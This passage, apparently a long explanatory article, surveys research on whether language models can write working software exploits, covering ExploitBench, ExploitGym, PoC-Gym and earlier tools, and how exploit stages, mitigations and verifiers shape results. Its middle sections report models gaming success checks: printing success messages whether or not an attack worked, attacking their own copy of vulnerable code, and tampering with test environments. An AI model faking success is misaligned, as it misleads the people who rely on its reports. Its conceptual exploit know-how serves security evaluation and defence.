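# Can large language models write working software exploits? The evidence, and the limits set by large codebases and Android inter-component communication

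## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the language models tested on them

An exploit is an input or a program that uses a flaw in software to cause a real security breach, such as running code that the machine's owner never authorised. Writing one has traditionally been slow work for a small number of specialists. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to read and write computer code from very large collections of text. Researchers, AI companies and governments now test whether these models can write exploits too. The answer affects how safely a company can release a model and how quickly everyone else has to repair their software.

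### From flaw to exploit

Software contains many mistakes, most of which have little to do with security. In January 2013, the public bug database for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, held more than 103,000 open entries, according to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, an overview by a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. A mistake becomes a vulnerability when it lets someone break the software's security rules. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines one as a weakness that someone may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". Much of the argument about language models depends on the difference between exploiting a vulnerability and triggering it.

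Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.6.2 and iPadOS 18.6.2* (2025) describes a vulnerability in the iPhone's image-processing software, which could write data outside the memory set aside for it. A picture file that makes the software do this is a triggering input, and on its own it may only cause a crash. An exploit would be a picture designed so that the misplaced data does something useful to an attacker, such as giving them control of the program. Apple released a fix on 20 August 2025 and said it knew of a report that someone may already have used the flaw against specific people.

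To turn an input that triggers a bug into an exploit, an attacker often first gains partial powers, which security researchers call primitives, such as the ability to read memory that should be out of reach. Sometimes the bug can't be exploited at all. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that copies 12 bytes into a space declared as 10 bytes long. This is an error in C, but compilers commonly round such spaces up to 16 bytes, so the two extra bytes land in padding and do no harm. Nobody can tell this from the source code alone, because it depends on how the compiled program lays out its memory.

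Some papers use "proof of concept" for an input that only triggers a flaw, while others use it for a complete exploit. A claim that a model "produced a proof of concept" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning is intended.

A known vulnerability, or N-day, is one that somebody has already disclosed, usually with a patch. An unknown vulnerability, or zero-day, is one that the software's maintainers have not yet heard of. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a report by Google's threat analysts (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), uses "zero-day" more narrowly, counting a flaw only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. It reports 90 of these in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These counts leave out flaws that friendly researchers found and reported first, and attacks that went undetected.

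Known vulnerabilities stay dangerous after a patch appears, because many users install it late and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Charrier and colleagues also report that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread exploitation by multiple groups is shrinking.

### What mitigations do

Since nobody can remove every flaw, makers of operating systems and processors add mitigations, which are built-in defences that leave flaws in place but make them harder to exploit. One common mitigation prevents any region of memory from being both writable and executable, so that data an attacker inserts cannot run as code. Another places the parts of a program at random addresses, so that an exploit relying on a fixed address will probably crash the program instead of taking it over.

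A newer kind of defence attaches a secret tag to each piece of memory and stops the program when a request arrives with the wrong tag. Apple built this into the iPhone 17, and its own attack team tested the design from 2020 to 2025. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* reports that the team could not rebuild any of the earlier real-world attacks it tried against the new defence. This is Apple's account of its own product, though it acknowledges that there is "no such thing as perfect security".

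These mitigations also cover only flaws that corrupt memory, which Charrier and colleagues count as roughly 35% of the zero-days of 2025. Many of the others let an attacker insert commands into a program that then carries them out, and randomising addresses does nothing to prevent that. So when a paper reports that a model broke into a "hardened" target, meaning software with its production mitigations switched on, the reader needs to know which mitigations were on and whether they applied to the flaw.

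### Agents, tokens and context windows

An agent is a language model working in a loop with tools such as a command line and a debugger (a program for inspecting other programs as they run). The model outputs a request to read a file or run a command, ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. This lets an agent run a program it has written and see any errors, whereas a chatbot relies on the user to run the program and report them.

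The loop suits exploit writing because a first attempt rarely works, and the reason it failed often depends on details that only show up when the program runs. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers the vulnerability, and allowed two hours per task. On the tasks it solved, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview needed an average of about 225 calls over about 55 minutes. Each call is one turn of the loop, or part of one. A test that allows a model only one answer measures something quite different, so results from the two kinds of test should not be combined in one trend line.

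Language models process text as tokens, chunks that are often a word or a piece of a word. The context window is the number of tokens a model can process at once, and several current models have windows of a million tokens. If a line of code is roughly ten tokens, a small Linux utility of 3,400 lines, like one of the programs Avgerinos and colleagues tested, takes up about 34,000 tokens and fits easily. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has tens of millions of lines and would fill the same window hundreds of times over.

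An agent's context window fills with both the code it reads and the record of its own work, including commands, error messages and abandoned ideas. On a long task, the agent must eventually drop or summarise some of this. Working in a loop does let the agent search a large codebase and open only the files it needs, but it must first identify those files.

### Exploit writing before language models

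Attempts to automate exploit writing predate language models. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, compared five Microsoft programs with their patched versions and automatically derived inputs that attacked the flaws the patches had fixed. They defined an exploit loosely, as any input that the patch's new safety check would reject, which is closer to a triggering input in the sense used above.

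The Carnegie Mellon group then set itself the full problem: given a program, find a flaw and produce a working exploit with as little human help as possible. Avgerinos and colleagues stated the goal as a formula. An input x is an exploit if

B(x) ∧ E(x) = true

where B(x) holds when x drives the program into an unsafe operation, and E(x) holds when x also makes the attacker's code run. A triggering input satisfies B alone. Ordinary program verification tries to prove that no input can break a safety rule. The group turned this round and searched for an input that does.

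The search relied on symbolic execution. The tool runs a program on a symbol that stands for any input, rather than on a particular input, and at each branch it records the condition for going each way. At the end of a path, it has a list of the conditions an input must meet to follow that path. It adds the conditions for a successful exploit and passes the list to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them. If the solver finds such values, those values are the exploit, which the tool runs to check that it works.

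This worked well on some programs. The 2011 system, AEG, produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, two of them for previously unreported flaws, and took just under two minutes on average. Its successor, Mayhem, did not need source code. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues (2012) used it to demonstrate 29 exploitable vulnerabilities in Linux and Windows programs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later sponsored the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated systems of this type. The *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) covers winners of the contest, including Mayhem.

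Both systems, though, handled only two classic types of flaw and left more complicated memory errors for later work. Neither was designed to defeat the common mitigations, which Cha and colleagues wrote would probably protect real systems against Mayhem's exploits. The same group had shown separately, however, that software could often adapt an exploit to get past the defences of the day. AEG needed the source code, and a person had to supply part of the input for six of its 16 exploits. In ten of its 29 cases, Mayhem started from an input already known to crash the program. It also handled only about 30 of the requests a program can make to Linux, and could not analyse programs whose parallel threads interact.

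Program size was a bigger problem. Each branch can double the number of paths, so 30 branches in a row can allow more than a billion. The group found ways to skip unpromising paths, but according to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, as of February 2013 such tools typically handled programs the size of common Linux utilities. They could not handle Internet Explorer or Adobe Reader, where the flaws were deep inside the program. Heelan, who used a similar method in 2009, judges in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* that it works in some settings with limited protections but is not a reasonable path to real-world exploit generation.

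### Why the skill is dual-use

The Carnegie Mellon group presented its tools as a help to defenders, since developers can use working exploits to decide which bugs to fix first. In one experiment, the researchers fed extreme inputs to 1,168 programs from Debian, another version of Linux. In about 13 minutes they had 756 crashes, which they traced to 52 distinct bugs. They checked each bug by hand and found that five were exploitable. Mayhem wrote working exploits for four of those five, taking at most 28 seconds for each.

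An exploit also proves that a flaw is serious, but a failed attempt by a language model or any other tool does not show that the flaw is harmless. Mayhem missed the fifth bug because a single superfluous condition overwhelmed its solver. Once the researchers removed that condition, Mayhem needed under five seconds.

Defenders routinely use evidence of exploitation. In the public record of the iPhone flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-43300* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA marks exploitation as "active", which is a strong reason to patch at once. Apple's attack team was also doing defensive work when it tried to break the company's new mitigation.

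Attackers need the same skill, and some pay heavily for it. Apple estimates that the exploit chains in the most advanced iPhone spyware cost millions of dollars. Among the 2025 zero-day attacks they could attribute, Charrier and colleagues linked more to companies selling surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups. They also linked nine zero-days to groups that were probably or certainly after money. Good exploits are scarce and expensive, which partly protects ordinary users. A tool that makes them cheap helps the developer with 52 bugs to sort, but it also lowers the expertise an attacker needs, as Wang and colleagues point out. The tool's output is the same in both cases, so a model developer cannot easily allow one use and forbid the other.

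### The question in 2024

Language models seemed to offer what older tools lacked because they can read code somewhat as a programmer does, using names, comments and familiar patterns, without working through every path. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) proposes using them to steer symbolic execution towards the critical parts of a codebase, but cautions that their answers are probabilistic, while a solver's are exact.

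But size also seemed to be a problem for language models. In 2024 Lee, Vijayakumar and colleagues, in *Static Detection of Filesystem Vulnerabilities in Android Systems*, named large, complex codebases and inter-component communication (the messages by which parts of Android apps call one another) as two weak points of language models. Both require a model to connect pieces of code that lie far apart, and in the Android case the connection may not be visible in either piece. Nobody could say at the time whether these limits would last or were due to that year's models and the tools and information researchers had given them.

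## What counts as a working exploit

Whether a language model can write exploits depends partly on what the tester counts as one. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the flaws and ran unauthorised code through 18 of them. Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, triggered 24 but ran code through none. On these results, both models can write exploits if a crash counts as success, but only Mythos Preview can if the exploit must run unauthorised code.

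### The stages of exploitation

An attacker usually works through several stages, which call for different skills. The first is to reach the faulty code by getting the program to execute the lines that contain the mistake. This does no harm by itself. The next is to trigger the flaw, which on its own may only crash the program.

The attacker then tries to turn the misbehaviour into a primitive. In V8 this takes two steps, because the engine keeps the objects that a web page creates inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of memory. A flaw typically gives the attacker primitives inside the sandbox first, such as the ability to read or change data there. The attacker must then escape the sandbox to gain general primitives, which work on all the memory of the running program. With those, the attacker can try to redirect the program to run code of their choosing. Even this gives only limited control.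 *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), likens it to taking control of one browser tab.

Defenders treat each stage as more urgent than the last. According to Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, a security team that sees a crash typically asks for a fix but doesn't give it high priority. General primitives usually convince defenders that the flaw is serious, though perhaps not urgent enough for a special update. Once someone has shown full control, the usual advice is to patch immediately.

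Some researchers have separate names for the early and late stages. *Antiproof* (2026) defines a "proof of vulnerability" as a test that shows a broken security rule in isolation, and a "proof of exploitability" as one that shows what an attacker could do to a deployed system. A flaw that lets someone read a single byte out of bounds can easily meet the first definition without ever meeting the second.

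### How ExploitBench grades each stage

ExploitBench divides the stages into 16 capabilities in five tiers: two for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the flaw, four for primitives inside the sandbox, five for general primitives outside it, and two for taking control of the program.

For each flaw, a model receives V8's source code from just before the fix, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it, and ordinary programming and debugging tools, but no input that triggers the flaw. The released engine's mitigations stay on, including the sandbox and address randomisation. A model has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose this limit because a time limit would penalise models that run on slow servers and a spending limit would penalise expensive ones. Each model attempts each flaw three times, and the main results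 count a capability if the model gained it in any attempt.

An automatic verifier decides whether a model has gained each capability. To check that a submission triggers the flaw, it runs the submission on the vulnerable and patched versions of V8 and compares the results. To check primitives and code execution, it sets a fresh random challenge that only an exploit with the claimed capability could meet, such as reporting a number the verifier has just placed in memory. It repeats the challenge three times with the memory arranged differently, and the exploit must pass every time. In the main runs, 429 submissions relied on a fixed memory address that the model had found or guessed, and none earned credit that way.

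### How the definition changes the result

The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in the main version of the test.

| Model | Reached faulty code | Triggered flaw | Primitive inside sandbox | General primitive | Ran code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
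| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model reached the faulty code for nearly every flaw, as expected, since the patch points to the lines. If triggering the flaw counts as success, Mythos Preview scores 90% and Opus 4.7 scores 59%. If success requires code execution, Mythos Preview scores 44% and all the others score zero. Second place also depends on the measure, going to GPT-5.5 for triggering flaws and to Gemini 3.1 Pro for primitives inside the sandbox.

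Four models (Haiku 4.5, MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1) could trigger some flaws but rarely or never turned one into a primitive. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained primitives but almost never escaped the sandbox. The sandbox was also the biggest obstacle for Mythos Preview, which gained primitives inside it for 35 flaws and outside it for 21. When Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox, it nearly always completed the exploit.

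Lee and Brumley argue that the weaker models did not simply run out of turns, since their attempts stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. This is reasonable evidence, though a larger turn budget would test the claim more directly. Results also depended on the kind of flaw. The publicly available models did best on flaws in which V8 mistakes one type of WebAssembly data for another. They gained no primitives from flaws in V8's compiler, which translates JavaScript into fast machine code. Exploiting those flaws requires reasoning about several rounds of optimisation and their timing. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds of flaw to run code.

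Even with a fixed definition of success, the number of successes depends on how the test is set up. In a second version, the test software sent models reminders to keep working and use their remaining turns well. The reminders raised the number of flaws for which GPT-5.5 obtained primitives inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8. Mythos Preview used 16 flaws to run code, down from 18. Cheng and colleagues count a flaw if the model succeeded in either version, so they report 21 for Mythos Preview.

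Confusing neighbouring stages can distort a result much more. Bugcrowd's announcement of the benchmark says GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for around 50% of vulnerabilities, but the paper reports that it did so for two of 41. GPT-5.5 gained primitives *inside* the sandbox for about half of the flaws (22 of 41 with reminders and 20 of 41 with OpenAI's own coding tool), so the announcement may have confused the two stages. With that coding tool, GPT-5.5 also ran code through one flaw, the only time a publicly available model did so in the paper.

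The sources disagree about who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that they ran all the experiments themselves, while Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran the Claude models and that the benchmark's creators verified the results. The figures describe the models of May 2026. Later models have saturated the benchmark, which now has a refreshed version.

### Reliability

An exploit that works one time in ten may be worth little, because a failed attempt can crash the target and alert its owner. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt, which often makes stability critical for exploits that people buy and sell.

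For the 18 flaws through which Mythos Preview ran code, the median was two successes in three attempts. The count of 18 therefore estimates what the model can do given several tries, and a single try would produce fewer exploits. Each try cost about $204 on average, compared with about $30 for Opus 4.7.

The verifier's repeated challenges reject exploits that work only by luck. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits succeeded only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had once discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex.

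But the verifier tests an exploit on one exact build of V8. A real target may run a slightly different version, or its memory may be in a different state. Lee and Brumley's grading doesn't cover these differences or the work of turning a demonstration into a usable attack, including avoiding detection and keeping access afterwards. They warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks.

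### What verifiers get wrong

The Carnegie Mellon group's formula for an exploit requires both that the program perform an unsafe operation and that the attacker's code run, but many verifiers check only one of the two.

A crash test checks for the unsafe operation, usually with sanitizers, which are tools that stop a program when it misuses memory. It accepts flaws that nobody could exploit because, as *Antiproof* explains, the test may run with privileges an attacker would not have, or a mitigation may block the next step. It also misses flaws that don't cause a crash, such as the compiler flaws in V8. These make the engine produce wrong machine code, which sanitizers don't detect because it is not in itself a misuse of memory.

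Other verifiers look for the effect of an attack. In the ExploitGym benchmark, Wang and colleagues place a random secret where only unauthorised code can read it, so a model cannot pass by claiming success. The method suits many kinds of program, but it does not check how the model got in. *Ulysses* (2026), which uses this kind of test for attacks on web applications, calls it "mechanism blind" because an exploit of a different flaw would also pass if it had the same effect.

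This happens often. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 captured it in 210 and used the intended flaw in 120. The extra captures are errors if a developer wants to judge how serious a particular flaw is, but they are real breaches, and Wang and colleagues regard them as an important sign of capability in their own right.

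One remedy is to run the exploit again on the patched program. *BountyBench* (2025) counts an exploit only if it succeeds before the patch and fails after it, which should exclude most attacks that use some other flaw. But a test can meet this condition without being an exploit. *FaultLine* (Nitin, Ray and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) calls the definition of success "surprisingly non-trivial" and gives the example of a Java library that copies a user's text into an error message, where any code hidden in the text can then run. A test could check only whether harmless text appears in the message. It would run the faulty code and give a different result after the fix, but it would never inject any code.

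An effect test can also reject real exploits if it demands the wrong effect. *PoCGen* (2025), a system that writes exploits for JavaScript packages, requires a particular event for each type of flaw. According to its description, the check has no false negatives "by definition", but only because an exploit that doesn't cause the event counts as a failure. Nitin and colleagues mention a flaw that lets an attacker run the shutdown command and nothing else. A check that waits for some other program to run would reject every exploit for that flaw.

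Deciding whether an exploit used the intended flaw takes some interpretation, so Wang and colleagues have a language model decide after reading the exploit and the record of the attempt. To test this method, two of the researchers labelled a sample of successful attempts by hand, 58 of which had a clear answer. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In the other two cases, the Claude judge wrongly accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw.

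For most models, both judges scored each attempt and people settled the disagreements. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's attempts. It had wrongly accepted two of the 28 unrelated exploits in the sample, and at that rate about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistaken. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that the judge did not distort the overall result much. Model judges can also look for cheating more generally. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) uses one to catch exploits that depend on fabricated shortcuts or tampering with the test environment.

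Lee and Brumley avoid using models as judges because the verdict depends on the model, and the same model may not give the same verdict twice. Their verifier always gives the same result for the same submission and random challenge. But it rejects exploits that work only some of the time, as well as some that run code by a route it does not recognise. Anyone applying it to a different engine must also redesign some of the checks.

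It may also have a gap. Lee and Brumley say their checks are tied to the intended flaw by design, but Cheng and colleagues say the comparison with the patched build checks only the lower tiers. If so, a model could in principle earn credit at the higher tiers by exploiting a different flaw in the same old version of V8.

Human experts can catch many of these errors, but they are slow. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on 100 known web vulnerabilities. Checking the results took the researchers more than 121 hours, on top of more than 600 hours setting up the vulnerable applications.

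### When most "successes" are invalid

Verification is weakest when a model writes its own test of success. *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading this can be. In its system, PoC-Gym, a language model writes a proof of concept for a known flaw in a Java project. This is a short Java program that attacks the project through its public functions and produces a visible sign of success, such as a file that only the attack should have created. The paper tested PoC-Gym on 20 real vulnerabilities with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

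PoC-Gym accepted a program if it ran without errors and printed a success message. The researchers instructed the model to print the message only after checking that the attack had worked. In a second setting, they also gave the model a trace, a possible path from an attacker's input to the dangerous operation, and the program had to reach the end of that path. Afterwards they checked whether each accepted program had reached the real location of the flaw, then inspected programs by hand.

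Without traces, the three models passed the automatic check on 17, 17 and 18 of the 20 vulnerabilities, but only 8, 9 and 5 of those programs reached the real flaw. With traces, the models passed on 13, 13 and 5, and 9, 8 and 4 of those programs reached it. The traces removed many false successes without adding real ones. Gezgin and colleagues report that 44% of successes missed the flaw. That figure matches a simple average of the six failure rates (three models, with and without traces), while pooling all 83 successes gives 48%. After manual inspection, they report that 71.5% of programs were invalid.

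The body of the paper gives the 71.5% as a share of the successful programs, but the abstract refers to an inspection of both successful and failed ones, so it is not entirely clear what the figure is a share of. Either way, it describes the output of PoC-Gym, not that of FaultLine, the earlier system by Nitin and colleagues with which the paper compares PoC-Gym.

Some false successes came from programs that printed the success message whether or not the attack had worked. Other programs produced the expected outcome directly, without using the flaw. Others used the project's ordinary functions for a legitimate purpose, such as creating a file, and reported the result as a breach. In some cases the model wrote its own copy of the vulnerable code and attacked that instead of the real project. Errors from earlier steps also carried over. A model had written part of the description of each flaw,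 and 25% of these descriptions were unrelated to the actual vulnerability.

The PoC-Gym study covered only 20 vulnerabilities and three models from 2025, which is a small basis for a general failure rate, and newer models may well do better. It is better evidence that a check the model can satisfy by printing a message will overstate the model's ability, perhaps by a factor of two or more. Results from other samples point the same way. Nitin and colleagues ran FaultLine on 100 vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects. Its tests reached the faulty function in 31 projects, but only 16 were correct on manual inspection. A later version of the PoC-Gym study, *POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026), found that 65 programs from 338 runs reached the vulnerable code, covering 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities.

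Invalid exploits also waste defenders' time. h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) complain in *The PoC Pollution Problem*, written for the security company GreyNoise, that broken AI-generated exploits are flooding public collections. Engineers who use published exploits to build attack detectors then have to work out which ones are real.

### What an all-or-nothing test misses

Loose tests exaggerate what models can do, but a strict test can understate it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ExploitGym gives credit only for code execution. A model that can read and write any memory but gets no further scores the same as one that achieves nothing. They also note that a sophisticated attacker could finish an agent's partial work. By that reasoning, Opus 4.7's score of zero for code execution in ExploitBench is misleading, because the model had gained primitives inside the sandbox for 12 flaws.

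How much those 12 partial results would help an attacker depends on the work that remains, which in V8 is difficult. The sandbox exists to contain this kind of primitive, and it stopped nearly all the models. Opus 4.7's work would save an attacker who can already escape the sandbox the effort of the earlier stages, but it would be of little use to anyone else. Neither benchmark measured how much effort that is. General primitives, by contrast, usually led to code execution for Mythos Preview, which ran code through 18 of the 21 flaws for which it had them.

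It is also hard to predict which partial results will lead nowhere. *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) describes a 2001 flaw in sudo, a program that lets Unix users run certain commands with extra privileges. The flaw seemed to do little more than make sudo read memory out of bounds and crash. After a detailed analysis, the security expert Florian Weimer called an exploit "highly unlikely". Later that year someone published one that gave full administrator rights. Lee, who knows V8 well, made a similar misjudgement in dismissing the approach that Mythos Preview later used.

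Partial credit is misleading when people reduce it to a single number. The research group Epoch AI charts ExploitBench results as the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model gains. A model that, on every flaw, gained every capability through primitives inside the sandbox would score nine out of 16, or 56%, without ever running code. Reporting separate counts for each stage avoids this problem. Separate counts would add less in a test of web applications, where Lee and Brumley regard exploitation as essentially a single step.

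## Exploiting known vulnerabilities

An attacker who exploits a known vulnerability doesn't have to find it. A public advisory describes roughly what is wrong, the patch shows which code changed, and sometimes an input that crashes the program is also available. Most tests of language models give similar help, telling the model where the flaw is and asking for an exploit. Scores on these tests have risen a great deal since 2024, but they depend heavily on how much the model is told, which varies between tests.

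### Two early studies

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 15 published flaws in open-source software, most of them in web applications. Each model worked as an agent with a browser, a command line and web search, and could read the flaw's public description. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, exploited none.

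The 87% is the share of flaws that GPT-4 exploited in at least one of five tries. On a single try, it succeeded 40% of the time. At $3.52 a try, that comes to about $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with the researchers' rough estimate of $25 for half an hour of an expert's time.

When Fang and colleagues removed the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws. They concluded that finding a flaw is much harder for the model than exploiting it. This is probably right, but GPT-4 had correctly identified five of the flaws, so it failed to exploit at least four that it had found.

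The paper attracted press coverage and some scepticism. Ten days after it appeared, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) disputed its conclusions and described the data set as small and made up mostly of flaws in web software. With a data set this small, 13 successes in 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, even if the flaws had been a random sample. The focus on web software also matters because exploiting a web application usually involves none of the memory manipulation that makes V8 or an operating system difficult to exploit.

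GPT-4 could search the web, so it may also have followed public explanations of how to exploit the flaws. It can't simply have remembered all the answers, because it exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended. Fang and colleagues point out that many disclosures contain no step-by-step instructions, but that leaves open how many of the 13 successes GPT-4 worked out itself.

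A year later, *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) reported a much more reassuring result. ("Script kiddies" are novices who attack with tools they don't understand.) The researchers used five exercises from security teaching labs, covering classic flaws such as memory buffer overflows. Because the exercises are public and models may have trained on them, the researchers also made a second version with meaningless names for every variable and function. None of the five models tested solved any of the rewritten exercises.

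Some models seemed to solve two of the exercises in their original form. One small open model did best on the originals and much worse on the rewritten ones. Jin and colleagues suggest that the models had either seen the exercises in training or relied on the names to understand the code. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because renaming removes both kinds of help.

The study is weak evidence about what models could do, even in 2025. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three open models with at most eight billion parameters, but none of the reasoning models that had recently come out. A second language model criticised each attempt and asked for improvements, for up to 15 rounds, but neither model received the results of running the exploit. GPT-4o typically made only one or two errors per attempt. An agent could have noticed many of the common errors, such as miscalculating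 a distance in memory, by running the code.

### ExploitGym

In May 2026 Wang and colleagues published results on a much larger scale, using the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs and libraries, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. The rest come from V8 (185) and the Linux kernel (193).

The agent has two hours for each task. It gets a short description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, the source code and the compiled program. It doesn't get the patch, and it has almost no internet access, so it can't look up a published exploit.

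Most of the triggering inputs came from automatic bug-finding tools or from the people who reported the flaws. When a flaw had none, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and checked it by hand. Some of the kernel flaws already had complete public exploits, so the researchers removed everything except the code that triggered the flaw.

The mitigations and the AI companies' safety filters were both off in the main runs. The table shows how many tasks each model solved and how many of those it solved again in a later run with mitigations on.

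| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All tasks (898) | Solved again with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

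Mythos Preview solved 17% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 13%. Wang and colleagues describe difficulty rising steeply from ordinary programs to V8 to the kernel. The raw counts fit this, but there are almost three times as many tasks from ordinary programs as from V8. The three best models solved about the same share of each. Mythos Preview solved 21% of both, and GPT-5.5 solved 14% and 15%. V8 does separate these three from the other four models, which solved only seven V8 tasks between them.

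The kernel is harder to exploit. Mythos Preview's success rate fell to 6% there, and GPT-5.4 solved a single task. Wang and colleagues give several reasons. All the programs on a machine share the kernel's memory, so its layout keeps changing in ways an attacker can't easily predict. Many kernel flaws appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, and the attacker doesn't fully control the timing. An exploit for one version or configuration may fail on another. An attempt that crashes the kernel leaves little information about what went wrong, so the agent loses feedback it depends on. GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin, solving 22 kernel tasks, nearly twice as many as Mythos Preview.

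The domains also contain different mixtures of flaws, so the comparison reflects more than differences in software. Within V8, models did better on flaws reported by people than on flaws found by automatic tools. People tend to report flaws with an obvious security impact, while a tool reports every crash.

The highest achievable score is unknown, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit and Wang and colleagues don't have a known exploit for every task. Across every run in the study, including some that lasted longer than two hours, the models solved 239 different tasks between them. Mythos Preview's 157 is 17% of all the tasks, but about two-thirds of those that at least one model solved.

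The time limit held back the best model, Mythos Preview, which was still solving new tasks well after two hours when allowed six hours per task. Opus 4.6, given the same six hours, stopped making progress after about half an hour, at roughly 15 successes. A model can also score low because it gives up early. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and in the records of its attempts it often decided the flaw was unexploitable and stopped. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

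GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $35 per task. Since most tasks ended in failure, that works out at about $260 for each one it solved.

### What happened with mitigations on

Wang and colleagues then reran each model's solved tasks with standard mitigations switched on. All three kinds of software had randomised memory addresses. Ordinary programs also had hidden marker values in memory that reveal when data has overrun its space. V8 had its sandbox enabled, and the kernel restricted a feature that gives ordinary users access to more kernel code.

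Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved: 25 in ordinary programs, 17 in V8 and three in the kernel. GPT-5.5 succeeded again on 21 of its 120: ten in ordinary programs, three in V8 and eight in the kernel. GPT-5.4 succeeded again on three of its 54. The other four models had solved 38 tasks between them and succeeded again on none.

These old, widely deployed defences still stopped most of the exploits, so the headline figure of 157 alone overstates the threat to well-configured software. Mythos Preview's 45 successes are 5% of the whole benchmark.

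But the protection depends heavily on which model is attacking. The V8 defences stopped 24 of GPT-5.5's 27 exploits but only 21 of Mythos Preview's 38. Tests against only Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would have suggested that the defences always worked. A defence that stops today's models may therefore fail against next year's.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain. A model that solves a task once may fail it the next time under the same conditions, and the study didn't rerun the solved tasks with mitigations still off for comparison, so some of the lost successes may be ordinary variation. The researchers also didn't retry tasks that a model had failed the first time, and Mythos Preview might have solved a few of those with mitigations on.

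The V8 tests ran the engine by itself, without the further sandbox that surrounds it in Chrome, so the 17 successes do not show that the same exploits could take over a user's machine.

### Kernel primitives in KEX-bench

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested only the middle of the exploitation process. In its benchmark, KEX-bench, published in September 2026, agents have to produce an exploit primitive, not a complete exploit.

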